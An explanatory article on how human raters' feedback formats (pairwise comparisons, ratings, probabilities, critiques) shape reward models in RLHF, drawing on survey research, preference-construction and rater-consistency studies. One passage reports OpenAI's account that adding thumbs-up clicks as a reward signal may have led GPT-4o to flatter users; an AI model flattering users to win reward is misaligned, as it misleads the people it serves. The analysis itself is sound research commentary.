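# How feedback formats tax human raters and shape the values that reach reward models

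## What do raters do, and how do their answers become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. It is used for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as whether a story grips its reader. Developers pay people, called raters, to judge AI responses for training or evaluation. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to give any response a single score. The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring responses, or has it generate several and keeps the one with the highest score.

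The elicitation format, the form in which the developer requests a judgement, strongly affects how raters answer. A rater may pick the better of two responses (a pairwise comparison), score one response (a rating), state a probability or write a critique. These tasks demand different mental work, and people who find the work hard take shortcuts. The reward model receives their answers as labels, in the same form as answers that reflect a considered opinion.

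### Four ways to ask about the same two answers

Suppose a user asks why the sky turns red at sunset. Response A explains in two sentences that light from a low sun passes through more air, which scatters away most of the blue. Response B has six friendly paragraphs with headings and one error, the claim that air scatters red light more strongly than blue.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees the prompt, any earlier conversation and both responses, usually side by side, and clicks a button to record a preference. The number of options varies. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave raters six options, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid, and they had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. In *Memory-Aware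 Reward Modeling* (2026), participants had five options, with "about the same" in the middle, and could add a note. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen raters read two long research reports in full, then had only two options and had to write a line giving the main reason for their choice.

To give a rating, a rater judges one response at a time. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each of two responses on five-point (Likert) scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing them. A thumbs-up button is also a rating, on a two-point scale.

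A rater might give a probability, such as a 70% chance that Response A is better. The developer can train directly on that probability as a soft label, with a target of 0.7 instead of the 1 that choosing A outright would give.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to write a critique of two to ten sentences on each response. Each critique opened with a set phrase that rated the response on a scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Raters saw two responses in sequence and could look back at both before finalising. Other raters then rewrote the responses to follow the critiques. A good critique of Response B would name the mistake about red light, which a click cannot record.

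### From a click to a score

A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. In the version that Wang and colleagues built for HelpSteer2-Preference, one extra layer takes the model's internal representation at the end of the response and turns it into a number, r. To learn from comparisons, the developer needs a rule that connects two such numbers to one choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

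P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives Response A a score of 1.5 and Response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes B's score up and A's score down. Over many similar judgements, the loss is lowest when the predicted share of raters choosing A matches the observed share. If 73% of raters choose A, the scores settle about one unit apart, and if raters split evenly, the scores become equal.

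The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both changes no prediction, so comparisons alone can't show whether both explanations were excellent or both were useless. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the chosen answer is often just better than the one it was compared with, not correct in any global sense.

Ratings use a different loss. The model predicts the raters' mark, and training minimises the squared error, (r − s)², where r is the prediction and s is the mark. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 4, a response with an average mark of 3.7 and a prediction of 2.7 contributes a loss of 1. With this loss, the absolute level of the prediction matters. The loss also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which few raters would accept.

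Wang and colleagues could test the two losses on matched data because their raters had both scored and compared the same responses. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, plain Bradley–Terry 91.5, and a Bradley–Terry model initialised from the regression model 92.7. This is weak evidence for preferring either format, because the differences are small and come from a single benchmark. The same NVIDIA team stopped using RewardBench the next year, partly because of artefacts in its answer key.

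Some developers have stopped using the Bradley–Terry model. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision-language model from ByteDance whose reward model reads both responses together and outputs a token indicating which is better. The developers run it with the responses in both orders to offset position effects, and found it more robust than a Bradley–Terry model.

### What the pipeline discards

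Raters supply much more information than the training loss uses. Anthropic's early RLHF work recorded the strength of each preference on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced the answers to a binary signal for training. A rater who found Response A slightly neater and one who thought an error disqualified Response B would therefore produce the same training signal, that A was chosen.

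Training can use the strength of a preference, but the benefit depends on the method. Wang and colleagues tried two methods, with a strength m of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The first subtracts m from the score gap in the loss formula, so stronger preferences require a bigger gap. It scored 91.5, the same as ignoring strength. The second multiplies the loss by m, so one "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings. It scored 92.7.

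Filtering and averaging also remove disagreement between raters. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five raters judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three answers closest to one another, dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were more than two steps apart, and rounded the average. If two raters slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the average rounds to zero. Such pairs made up 22% of the samples and were left out of training. Weighted kappa, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after the outliers were removed and 0.878 after the zeros were removed. By these figures, a little under half of the agreement in the finished dataset comes from the cleaning. The figure of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after similar filtering.

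There are decent reasons to filter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" answers were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some weak preferences are close to random. But filtering also removes the close calls, where the wording and layout of the question can presumably change an answer most easily.

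Raters' written reasons often never reach the model. The research-report study required raters to give a reason, but used it for auditing and quality control, not for training.

### The work of answering

*The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) sets out survey researchers' standard account of how people answer questions. A person comprehends the question, retrieves relevant information from memory, forms a judgement and maps that judgement onto a permitted response. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, applies the same four stages to people who label training data. It adds that respondents may go back a stage or skip one, and that errors can enter at every stage.

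Comprehension starts with reading. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation before the final response averages 2,638 characters and each response averages 1,695, so a rater comparing two responses reads about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words, before answering. Retrieval means recalling how light scatters, or looking it up. Judgement means deciding whether Response B's warmth and detail make up for its error. Mapping means expressing that judgement as "slightly better", a 3, or 70%.

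| Format | What the rater returns | Stage it loads most | What training usually uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A choice, sometimes with a strength | Comprehension of two texts, then judgement between them | The winner |
| Rating | A mark on a scale | Mapping, since the rater must decide what a 3 means | The average mark |
| Probability | A percentage | Judgement of one's own certainty, then mapping | A soft label |
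| Written critique | Sentences | Retrieval of facts and reasons, then putting them into words | Text for a model that writes critiques |

The third column is an inference from the tasks. Nobody seems to have measured all four formats stage by stage, but there is limited evidence for individual stages. On retrieval, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, tested the same raters under three conditions. Giving them notes on the type of task and on what a good answer needed raised the reward model's score by 1.1 points over its starting point. The full protocol, which also let raters consult search engines and strong language models, raised it by 3.2. On mapping, Wang and colleagues found in HelpSteer3-Preference that ratings from one vendor, Scale AI, clustered around "better" on either side of the scale, while those from another, Translated, clustered near the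 middle. The vendors may have trained their raters differently. Translated's raters also worked on the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on attention and working memory. Researchers usually measure it by asking people about a task they have just done. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, people score the task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version, they also make fifteen pairwise comparisons of the scales to show which mattered most to the workload, so the index combines two elicitation formats. Time on task is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A rater who spends eight seconds on the sunset pair may have found the choice easy, or may never have reached the paragraph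 with the error. Eckman and colleagues recommend recording time per item, revisions and stated confidence, and say that machine-learning pipelines lack such process data.

The fast rater may be satisficing, which means giving an answer that seems good enough without doing all the mental work the question calls for. Jon Krosnick took the term from the economist Herbert Simon and brought it into survey research in 1991. In the weak form, people go through all four stages carelessly. In the strong form, they skip retrieval and judgement and pick an answer that looks defensible. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when the task is hard, and when the respondent lacks ability or motivation. On the sunset pair, a satisficing rater might choose the longer response, or give both responses a 4.

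The harm this does depends on the kind of shortcut. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models rater behaviour by adding a temperature to the Bradley–Terry formula to reflect the rater's commitment. If low commitment halves the effective gap in the earlier example, the chance of choosing A falls from 0.73 to 0.62. The choices get noisier, but the rater still chooses A more often than B. A rater who always chooses the longer response, however, is consistent and has a preference for length that no temperature can represent.

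The same difficulty arises even with careful raters. A reward model assigns each response one score, as though every format measured the same hidden quantity. That holds only if equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference, which decision researchers call procedure invariance. It would fail if raters formed their preferences while answering, based on whatever the format made salient. Procedure invariance already looks doubtful in practice. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 raters score and compare the same responses, and got labels that were similar but not identical. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, propose treating all feedback as a measurement that depends on a "feedback state", which includes what the person knows, how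 exhausted they are and what the interface offers, none of which the Bradley–Terry formula includes.

### Human feedback as survey research

If a rating measures a person under particular conditions, survey research is relevant, because the field has decades of experience with such measurements. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest* that RLHF is itself a form of survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgements. They find that current practice falls short of the field's standards on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure), on defining whose opinions the data should represent, and on how developers combine and interpret the answers.

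The best evidence for the measurement half of this argument comes from ordinary labelling. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment with five designs of the same labelling task. Depending on the design, raters marked between 52% and 59% of items as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. The balanced accuracy of the resulting models also varied, from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. The effect could be larger or smaller when raters choose between chatbot responses instead of classifying items.

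The comparison with surveys is imperfect. Developers deliberately tell raters what a good answer looks like, which would ruin a poll. NVIDIA's instructions for HelpSteer3-Preference required code raters to check for sufficient comments and an established coding style, and multilingual raters to penalise replies in the wrong language. D'Alonzo and colleagues therefore call RLHF a hybrid of survey and content moderation, since the instructions also determine which behaviour the model may show. The aims also differ, because a survey estimates a quantity in a population, while a reward model has to generalise to responses that no rater saw. A developer may also want a chemist's opinion on a chemistry answer rather than a representative one.

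### Which formats developers disclose

Most of what developers have made public uses comparisons. Lambert describes training on relative judgements as common practice and ratings as mostly extra metadata. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets come closest, with comparisons on a six-step scale from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, and critiques from a pool of over 7,000.

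In May 2025, ByteDance disclosed a more demanding mix of feedback formats for Seed1.5-VL. Raters compared several responses on a five-point scale, picked the one that would need the least editing, highlighted faults and explained them in writing. The latest reward model provided a suggested ranking before they began, which ByteDance says made the work faster and more consistent. Eckman and colleagues warn that such pre-labelling can introduce automation bias, a tendency to go along with the machine's suggestion. Here, that could feed the reward model's mistakes back to it as human judgements.

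OpenAI has described using the lightest feedback format, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, with its own users. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed these clicks among the signals that shape its models. A follow-up in May, *expanding on sycophancy*, explained that an update had added the clicks as a further reward signal, and that this was one of several changes that may together have led the model to flatter its users. The follow-up also described side-by-side comparisons by users in tests of candidate models before release.

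Anthropic says less about the form of the question it asks raters. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (December 2025) lists human annotation among the company's data sources, and Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as ConductAtlas quotes it, describes paid workers doing "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection presumably means comparisons, but the phrase doesn't specify how many options the workers get or whether they can call a tie. So far, raters seem to have stated probabilities only in research.

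## Do raters hold a preference before they are asked for one?

Some raters have a settled preference on the sunset pair. They want a short, correct explanation and would choose Response A today, next week and under any sensible wording of the question. Others value both accuracy and warmth but have never decided how much of one they would give up for the other, so they have to work out an answer on the spot. A few don't care about sunsets or chatbots and choose a response only because the task requires it.

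### From settled preference to non-attitude

Since the 1960s, survey researchers have studied answers from people who have no opinion on the question. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, and many people seemed to be answering almost at random. Converse concluded that these people had no opinion to measure. Such answers, called non-attitudes, are given to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the spread of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

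The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often have no complete ranking of the options, so they build one when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant. In a well-known demonstration, people chose differently after reading about a 90% survival rate than after reading about a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

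Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference contains some information about what the rater values, because the rater is weighing things that matter to them. But the question also affects how much weight each one gets. If every rater sees the same question, it can bias all their answers in the same direction, and collecting more answers will not remove that bias.

### How often raters contradict themselves

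Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF researchers have put great effort into combining labels and very little into checking whether the labels are preferences. They looked for contradictions in two datasets. The first, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100.

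Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, because that is about one standard deviation of a rater's score differences. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM rate depends heavily on which pairs are included, and they report in an appendix a rate of 54.9% for a much larger pool with the same similarity cut-off.

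These rates overstate the problem, because items with similar embeddings don't always deserve the same score. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and raters can reasonably give different responses different scores. PluriHarms has a similar flaw. In four of its seven prompt pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of animal abuse. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistencies came from raters who gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

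The remaining three pairs make a better test because, in the judgement of the one researcher who classified them, they differ only in wording. Paired scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 observations and differed by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

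Comparing the averages for these pairs separates random error from systematic distortion. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes nearly cancelled out, with averages of 48 and 49. On the reactor pair, the average fell from 80 to 65. More raters would have made each average more precise, but would not have shown which wording's average to trust.

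### Forty-four repeated items

To rule out differences in the text, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which one rater gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The gaps between scores ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. They then sorted the cases by the likely cause of the gap.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
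| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting in reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact (the rater misread or misused the task) | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

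The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected for their inconsistency, and they acknowledge that the sample gives no base rate for ratings in general. The sorting was also interpretive, since the researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer a higher or lower score. Their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes is therefore nearly true by definition.

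Untouched sliders may explain some of the gaps. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of scores at exactly 50, from people who had not moved the slider, and four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model together, and a model replying to "thank you" can easily produce the same sentence twice. Some of the "repeats" may therefore be duplicates on a single screen, where the rater moved only one slider. Such labels would still be useless for training, but a developer could prevent them by requiring raters to move every slider.

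### Do inconsistent raters make harm labels more lenient?

The most worrying result suggests that unstable answers about harm lean toward lower scores. For each PluriHarms rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio by dividing the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it, and the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reportedly flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

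This ratio doesn't measure whether raters change their answers. Suppose a strict rater gives 100 to all five prompts about self-harm, while a discriminating rater gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 as the requests become more graphic. Both might give exactly the same scores a month later. But because the strict rater's scores have a high average and no variance within the theme, that rater looks consistent and severe, while the discriminating rater looks inconsistent and lenient. The ceiling of the scale could therefore produce much of the reported link. Dividing by the rater's own baseline corrects for people who score everything near 100, but not for people who reach the ceiling only on the harmful themes.

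The 18.6% also appears to add two separate counts together. In simulations that drew five raters per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 verdicts, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 17 flips alone would be about 11%. Keeping a random half of the raters would probably flip some verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would improve a reward model. If the ratio partly measures strictness, such a filter would make the labels harsher without necessarily making them more valid.

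Most raters in their data, however, had a ratio below 1, which means that their scores varied less within a theme than chance would predict. This is somewhat reassuring, because random clicking would not produce that pattern.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues introduced a different kind of experiment, which tests whether people know what they chose. Participants saw two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

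*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty raters recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. After four of the choices, the page asking for a justification showed the rejected response as the one the rater had selected. Raters caught only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters caught none. One rater had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The justification page instead showed a response stating that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

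The 91% figure is weaker evidence about the original choice than it appears, because the swap came after the click, when raters could no longer see the two responses side by side. A rater could have compared the responses carefully, chosen for good reasons and then trusted the page to show the one they had picked. The justifications support this reading to some extent. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to trace what each justification drew on. Only 21% drew on the swapped text, while 34.5% drew on the response the rater had chosen, without any objection, and 35.5% were too vague to trace.

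Some raters probably noticed the swap and kept quiet, since paid online workers have little reason to argue with the interface. Nine never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu replies that whether raters noticed makes no difference to a developer, who receives the same wrong label either way. That is true if a real annotation system swaps labels, but it doesn't show that the rater lacked a preference.

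The experiment mainly shows that raters don't hold firmly to their reasons, which matters for written justifications. In an earlier study of moral attitudes that Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, so people may be more attached to their moral views than to their opinion of a chatbot's paragraph. Testing whether a rater's first choice is stable would require showing the same pair again later, which Wu leaves for future work. Wu's separate experiments with corrupted labels measure how reward models respond to bad labels, but they don't estimate how common such labels are.

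### The same kidney, up to ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with their layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

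The larger of two studies analysed 52 participants. They picked their usual patient at least 99% of the time on three cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial cases. Of the 52, 47 changed an answer at least once.

The changes depended mainly on how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that answers to the controversial cases were more stable when that person's scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well. Participants took longer to give unusual answers than usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 on one controversial case), and when a pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. The amount of information wasn't the main problem either, since the patients in one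 of the easy cases differed on as many details as those in the hard ones.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found a similar range. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions, and they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers also fitted a model to each session to see whether people's priorities had changed. Some participants relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had made up their minds about what mattered. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should ignore the change if the cause is fatigue and follow it if the cause is reflection, but the developer can't tell which it was from a record of choices.

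Interviews can sometimes settle whether a rater already held a preference. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a detail was relevant while explaining their reasoning. One first said that a patient's expected working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. The participant constructed that preference during the interview, and it may well be better considered than the one it replaced.

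Kidney patients shown on a screen are simpler to compare than chatbot responses because a few numbers describe each patient. The nearest equivalent for AI outputs is the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### Unstable answers as weak preferences

This instability is not necessarily a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, which already assumes that people's choices vary. A rater can have a clear but mild preference and still often change their answer. If a rater chooses Response A 75% of the time, the model can represent that as a modest preference, with a score gap of about 1.1. That rater would give different answers on two separate occasions 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). A rater who favours one response 80% of the time would repeat their choice in 68% of comparisons, the rate in the *Memory-Aware* study.

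The kidney results fit this account well. Answers were almost perfectly stable when one patient had a clear advantage, and less stable when the patients were closely matched. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the argument for many constructed preferences and agree that training on a 75% choice can be defensible.

The model works less well for non-attitudes. A rater who is evenly torn and a rater who doesn't care will both choose A half the time, and the model treats them alike. This may do little harm when the goal is to rank responses. If 70% of raters choose A nine times out of ten and the other 30% click at random, A's overall share is 78%. The random clicks shrink the score gap from about 2.2 to 1.3 but leave A ahead. The harm is greater if the raters with no opinion all use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

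The account also fails when the answer depends on something the developer holds fixed. If every PluriHarms rater had seen only the first reactor prompt, their average would have been 80, and the developer could not have learned from the data that an equivalent wording scored 65. To treat such a preference as a probability across contexts, a developer has to collect answers in more than one context. Repeating the same question in the same interface would make the number look more reliable without removing the effect of the wording.

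How much a missing preference matters also depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own standards to new cases, raters who provide evidence about facts or community opinion, and raters with authority to decide on the public's behalf. Someone applying a company's policy, or checking whether air scatters red light more strongly than blue, needs no preference of their own. But if a developer asks people to decide for the public how a chatbot should discuss abortion, the result depends on their having a view that would stay the same if the wording changed.

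## What does choosing the better of two responses demand, and what does it favour?

Suppose a user whose biopsy has found early-stage cancer asks a chatbot how worried they should be. Response A is candid and gives the five-year survival rate, the chance that the cancer returns and the main side effects of treatment. Response B is reassuring and explains that treatment has improved, that many patients do well and that fear is normal, but it gives no figures. Both are accurate, and the rater must choose the better one.

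### From two texts to one click

The rater reads Response A, then remembers the gist or scrolls back to it while reading Response B. They match up corresponding parts, such as what each response says about the patient's outlook and treatment. For each difference, they decide which response does better and how much that matters. Then they combine these judgements into one verdict, even though figures and comfort can't be measured in the same unit.

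Responses are harder to compare when something appears in only one of them. The rater can compare the two accounts of the outlook, but Response B has nothing to compare with Response A's list of side effects. The rater has to judge how much that omission matters without a direct comparison.

Some teachers mark essays by comparing them in pairs, and their explanations give a rough idea of how many considerations go into choosing the better of two texts. In *When teachers compare argumentative texts*, 27 Flemish teachers explained their choices between students' essays. Their 596 explanations mentioned 2,054 aspects of the texts, or about 3.4 per comparison. People's explanations are an imperfect record of how they chose, as Wu's swapped responses showed, but these teachers evidently judged more than one quality.

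### Why comparing seems easier than scoring

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies from moment to moment, and that people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version of this "law of comparative judgement", the variation follows a normal distribution:

P(A over B) = Φ((q_A − q_B) / σ)

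Here q is an item's quality, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's quality exceeds B's by σ, people choose A 84% of the time. If the gap is a tenth of σ, they choose A 54% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one.

A rater comparing two responses doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means. A harsh rater is harsh on both responses, so the harshness cancels out. People are also bad at placing even simple things on an absolute scale. In a 1956 review, the psychologist George Miller reported that listeners could reliably identify only about six different pitches, although they can tell far more apart when they hear two in a row.

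Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, note that comparisons are popular because people assume they are easier than absolute scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this assumption with seven online tasks, each with 100 participants. Some participants gave a number for every item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers converted the first group's numbers into choices between paired items to compare error rates.

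| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
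| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

(For taglines and images, which have no correct answer, "error" means disagreement between participants.)

Comparison did better on every task, so people evidently don't compare by mentally scoring each item and subtracting one score from the other. The time savings are less impressive than they look if, as the description suggests, each item appeared in only one pair. The people comparing would then have given half as many answers, and per answer they would have been barely faster on ages and pitches, and slower on taglines.

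The two tasks that involved judging text are the most relevant to chatbots, and their results are weaker. Agreement on taglines hardly improved. People who compared paragraphs for spelling mistakes were wrong 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They spent so much less time on the paragraphs that many probably formed a general impression instead of counting mistakes. A rater looking for factual errors in two long responses could easily do the same.

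### Close pairs

Thurstone's formula predicts that people will judge close pairs inconsistently, but not how hard they will find the task. *The Complexity of Comparative Judgments in Assessing Argumentative Writing* (2021) measured teachers' pupil dilation, which increases with mental effort, while they compared essays of up to a page. Closer pairs took more effort when teachers' choices agreed with an earlier ranking of the essays, but choices that went against the ranking took high effort however far apart the essays were. Experienced teachers needed less effort. The eye tracker produced usable data for only 16 people, but an earlier study also found that assessors rated closer pairs as more complex to compare.

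In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which used chatbot responses, participants likewise stuck with a larger share of their "much better" choices (34 of 46, or 74%) than of their "slightly better" ones (17 of 29, or 59%).

Close pairs are the hardest to compare, which is a problem for developers because they should also teach a Bradley–Terry model the most. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, approximate the information in a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that A wins. That comes to 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for one that A wins 90% of the time. In their simulations, a method that selected informative pairs needed far fewer comparisons than random pairing. However, the simulations modelled raters' uncertainty about close pairs, but not their fatigue or any tendency to resort to choosing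 the longer response. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues instead leave pairs with nearly equal rewards out of their simulated comparisons, which removes the hardest comparisons.

### The most important attribute gets extra weight

When neither option is clearly better, people often choose the one that is better on the attribute that matters most to them. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes in Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. Programme X would reduce the deaths to 500 and cost $55 million a year. Programme Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose X.

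Other participants did a matching task. They saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y for an extra $43 million, so choosing it implies valuing a life at at least about $614,000. Someone who wrote $30 million as the cost of X implied a value of about $257,000 per life, and therefore a preference for Y when X costs $55 million. Only about 4% of the matching answers favoured X.

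Psychologists call this the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute influences choice more than it influences matching. The usual explanation is that people look for a reason they can defend when they choose, and "lives matter more than money" is enough. When they match, they have to work out how much money the difference in lives is worth. Neither answer necessarily reflects people's true values, since matching may draw too much attention to the quantity they have to fill in.

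Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response doesn't avoid the effect. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that strength judgements favoured the most important attribute, just as choices did. Ratings favoured it less than choices did but more than matching did. A six-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" is therefore unlikely to remove the problem.

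In *The Prominence Effect in Healthcare Priority Setting* (2022), 1,348 people, including international experts on setting health priorities, first stated what would make a cheaper treatment and a more effective one equally good. When they later had to choose between treatments they had called equal, members of the Swedish public chose the one with the better health outcome 92% of the time, and experts did so 84% of the time. People who are indifferent could always use health to break the tie, so these choices don't prove that they gave health more weight when choosing. But a Bradley–Terry model would convert the experts' 84% into a score gap of ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7, between treatments they had valued equally.

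The effect has limits. According to *Preference Construction under Prominence*, a doctoral dissertation on consumer choice, people's use of the most important attribute depends on how reliable they think the information about it is. Raters who care most about a chatbot's accuracy but can't check it might therefore choose based on something else, such as tone.

### Attributes that are easy to line up

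Ease of comparison, as well as importance, can give an attribute extra influence. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute–Task Compatibility as a Determinant of Consumer Preference Reversals*, found that shoppers gave more weight to "comparable" attributes, such as price, when they compared products directly. When they judged each product separately, they gave more weight to "enriched" attributes, such as brand name, which are harder to compare but mean more on their own.

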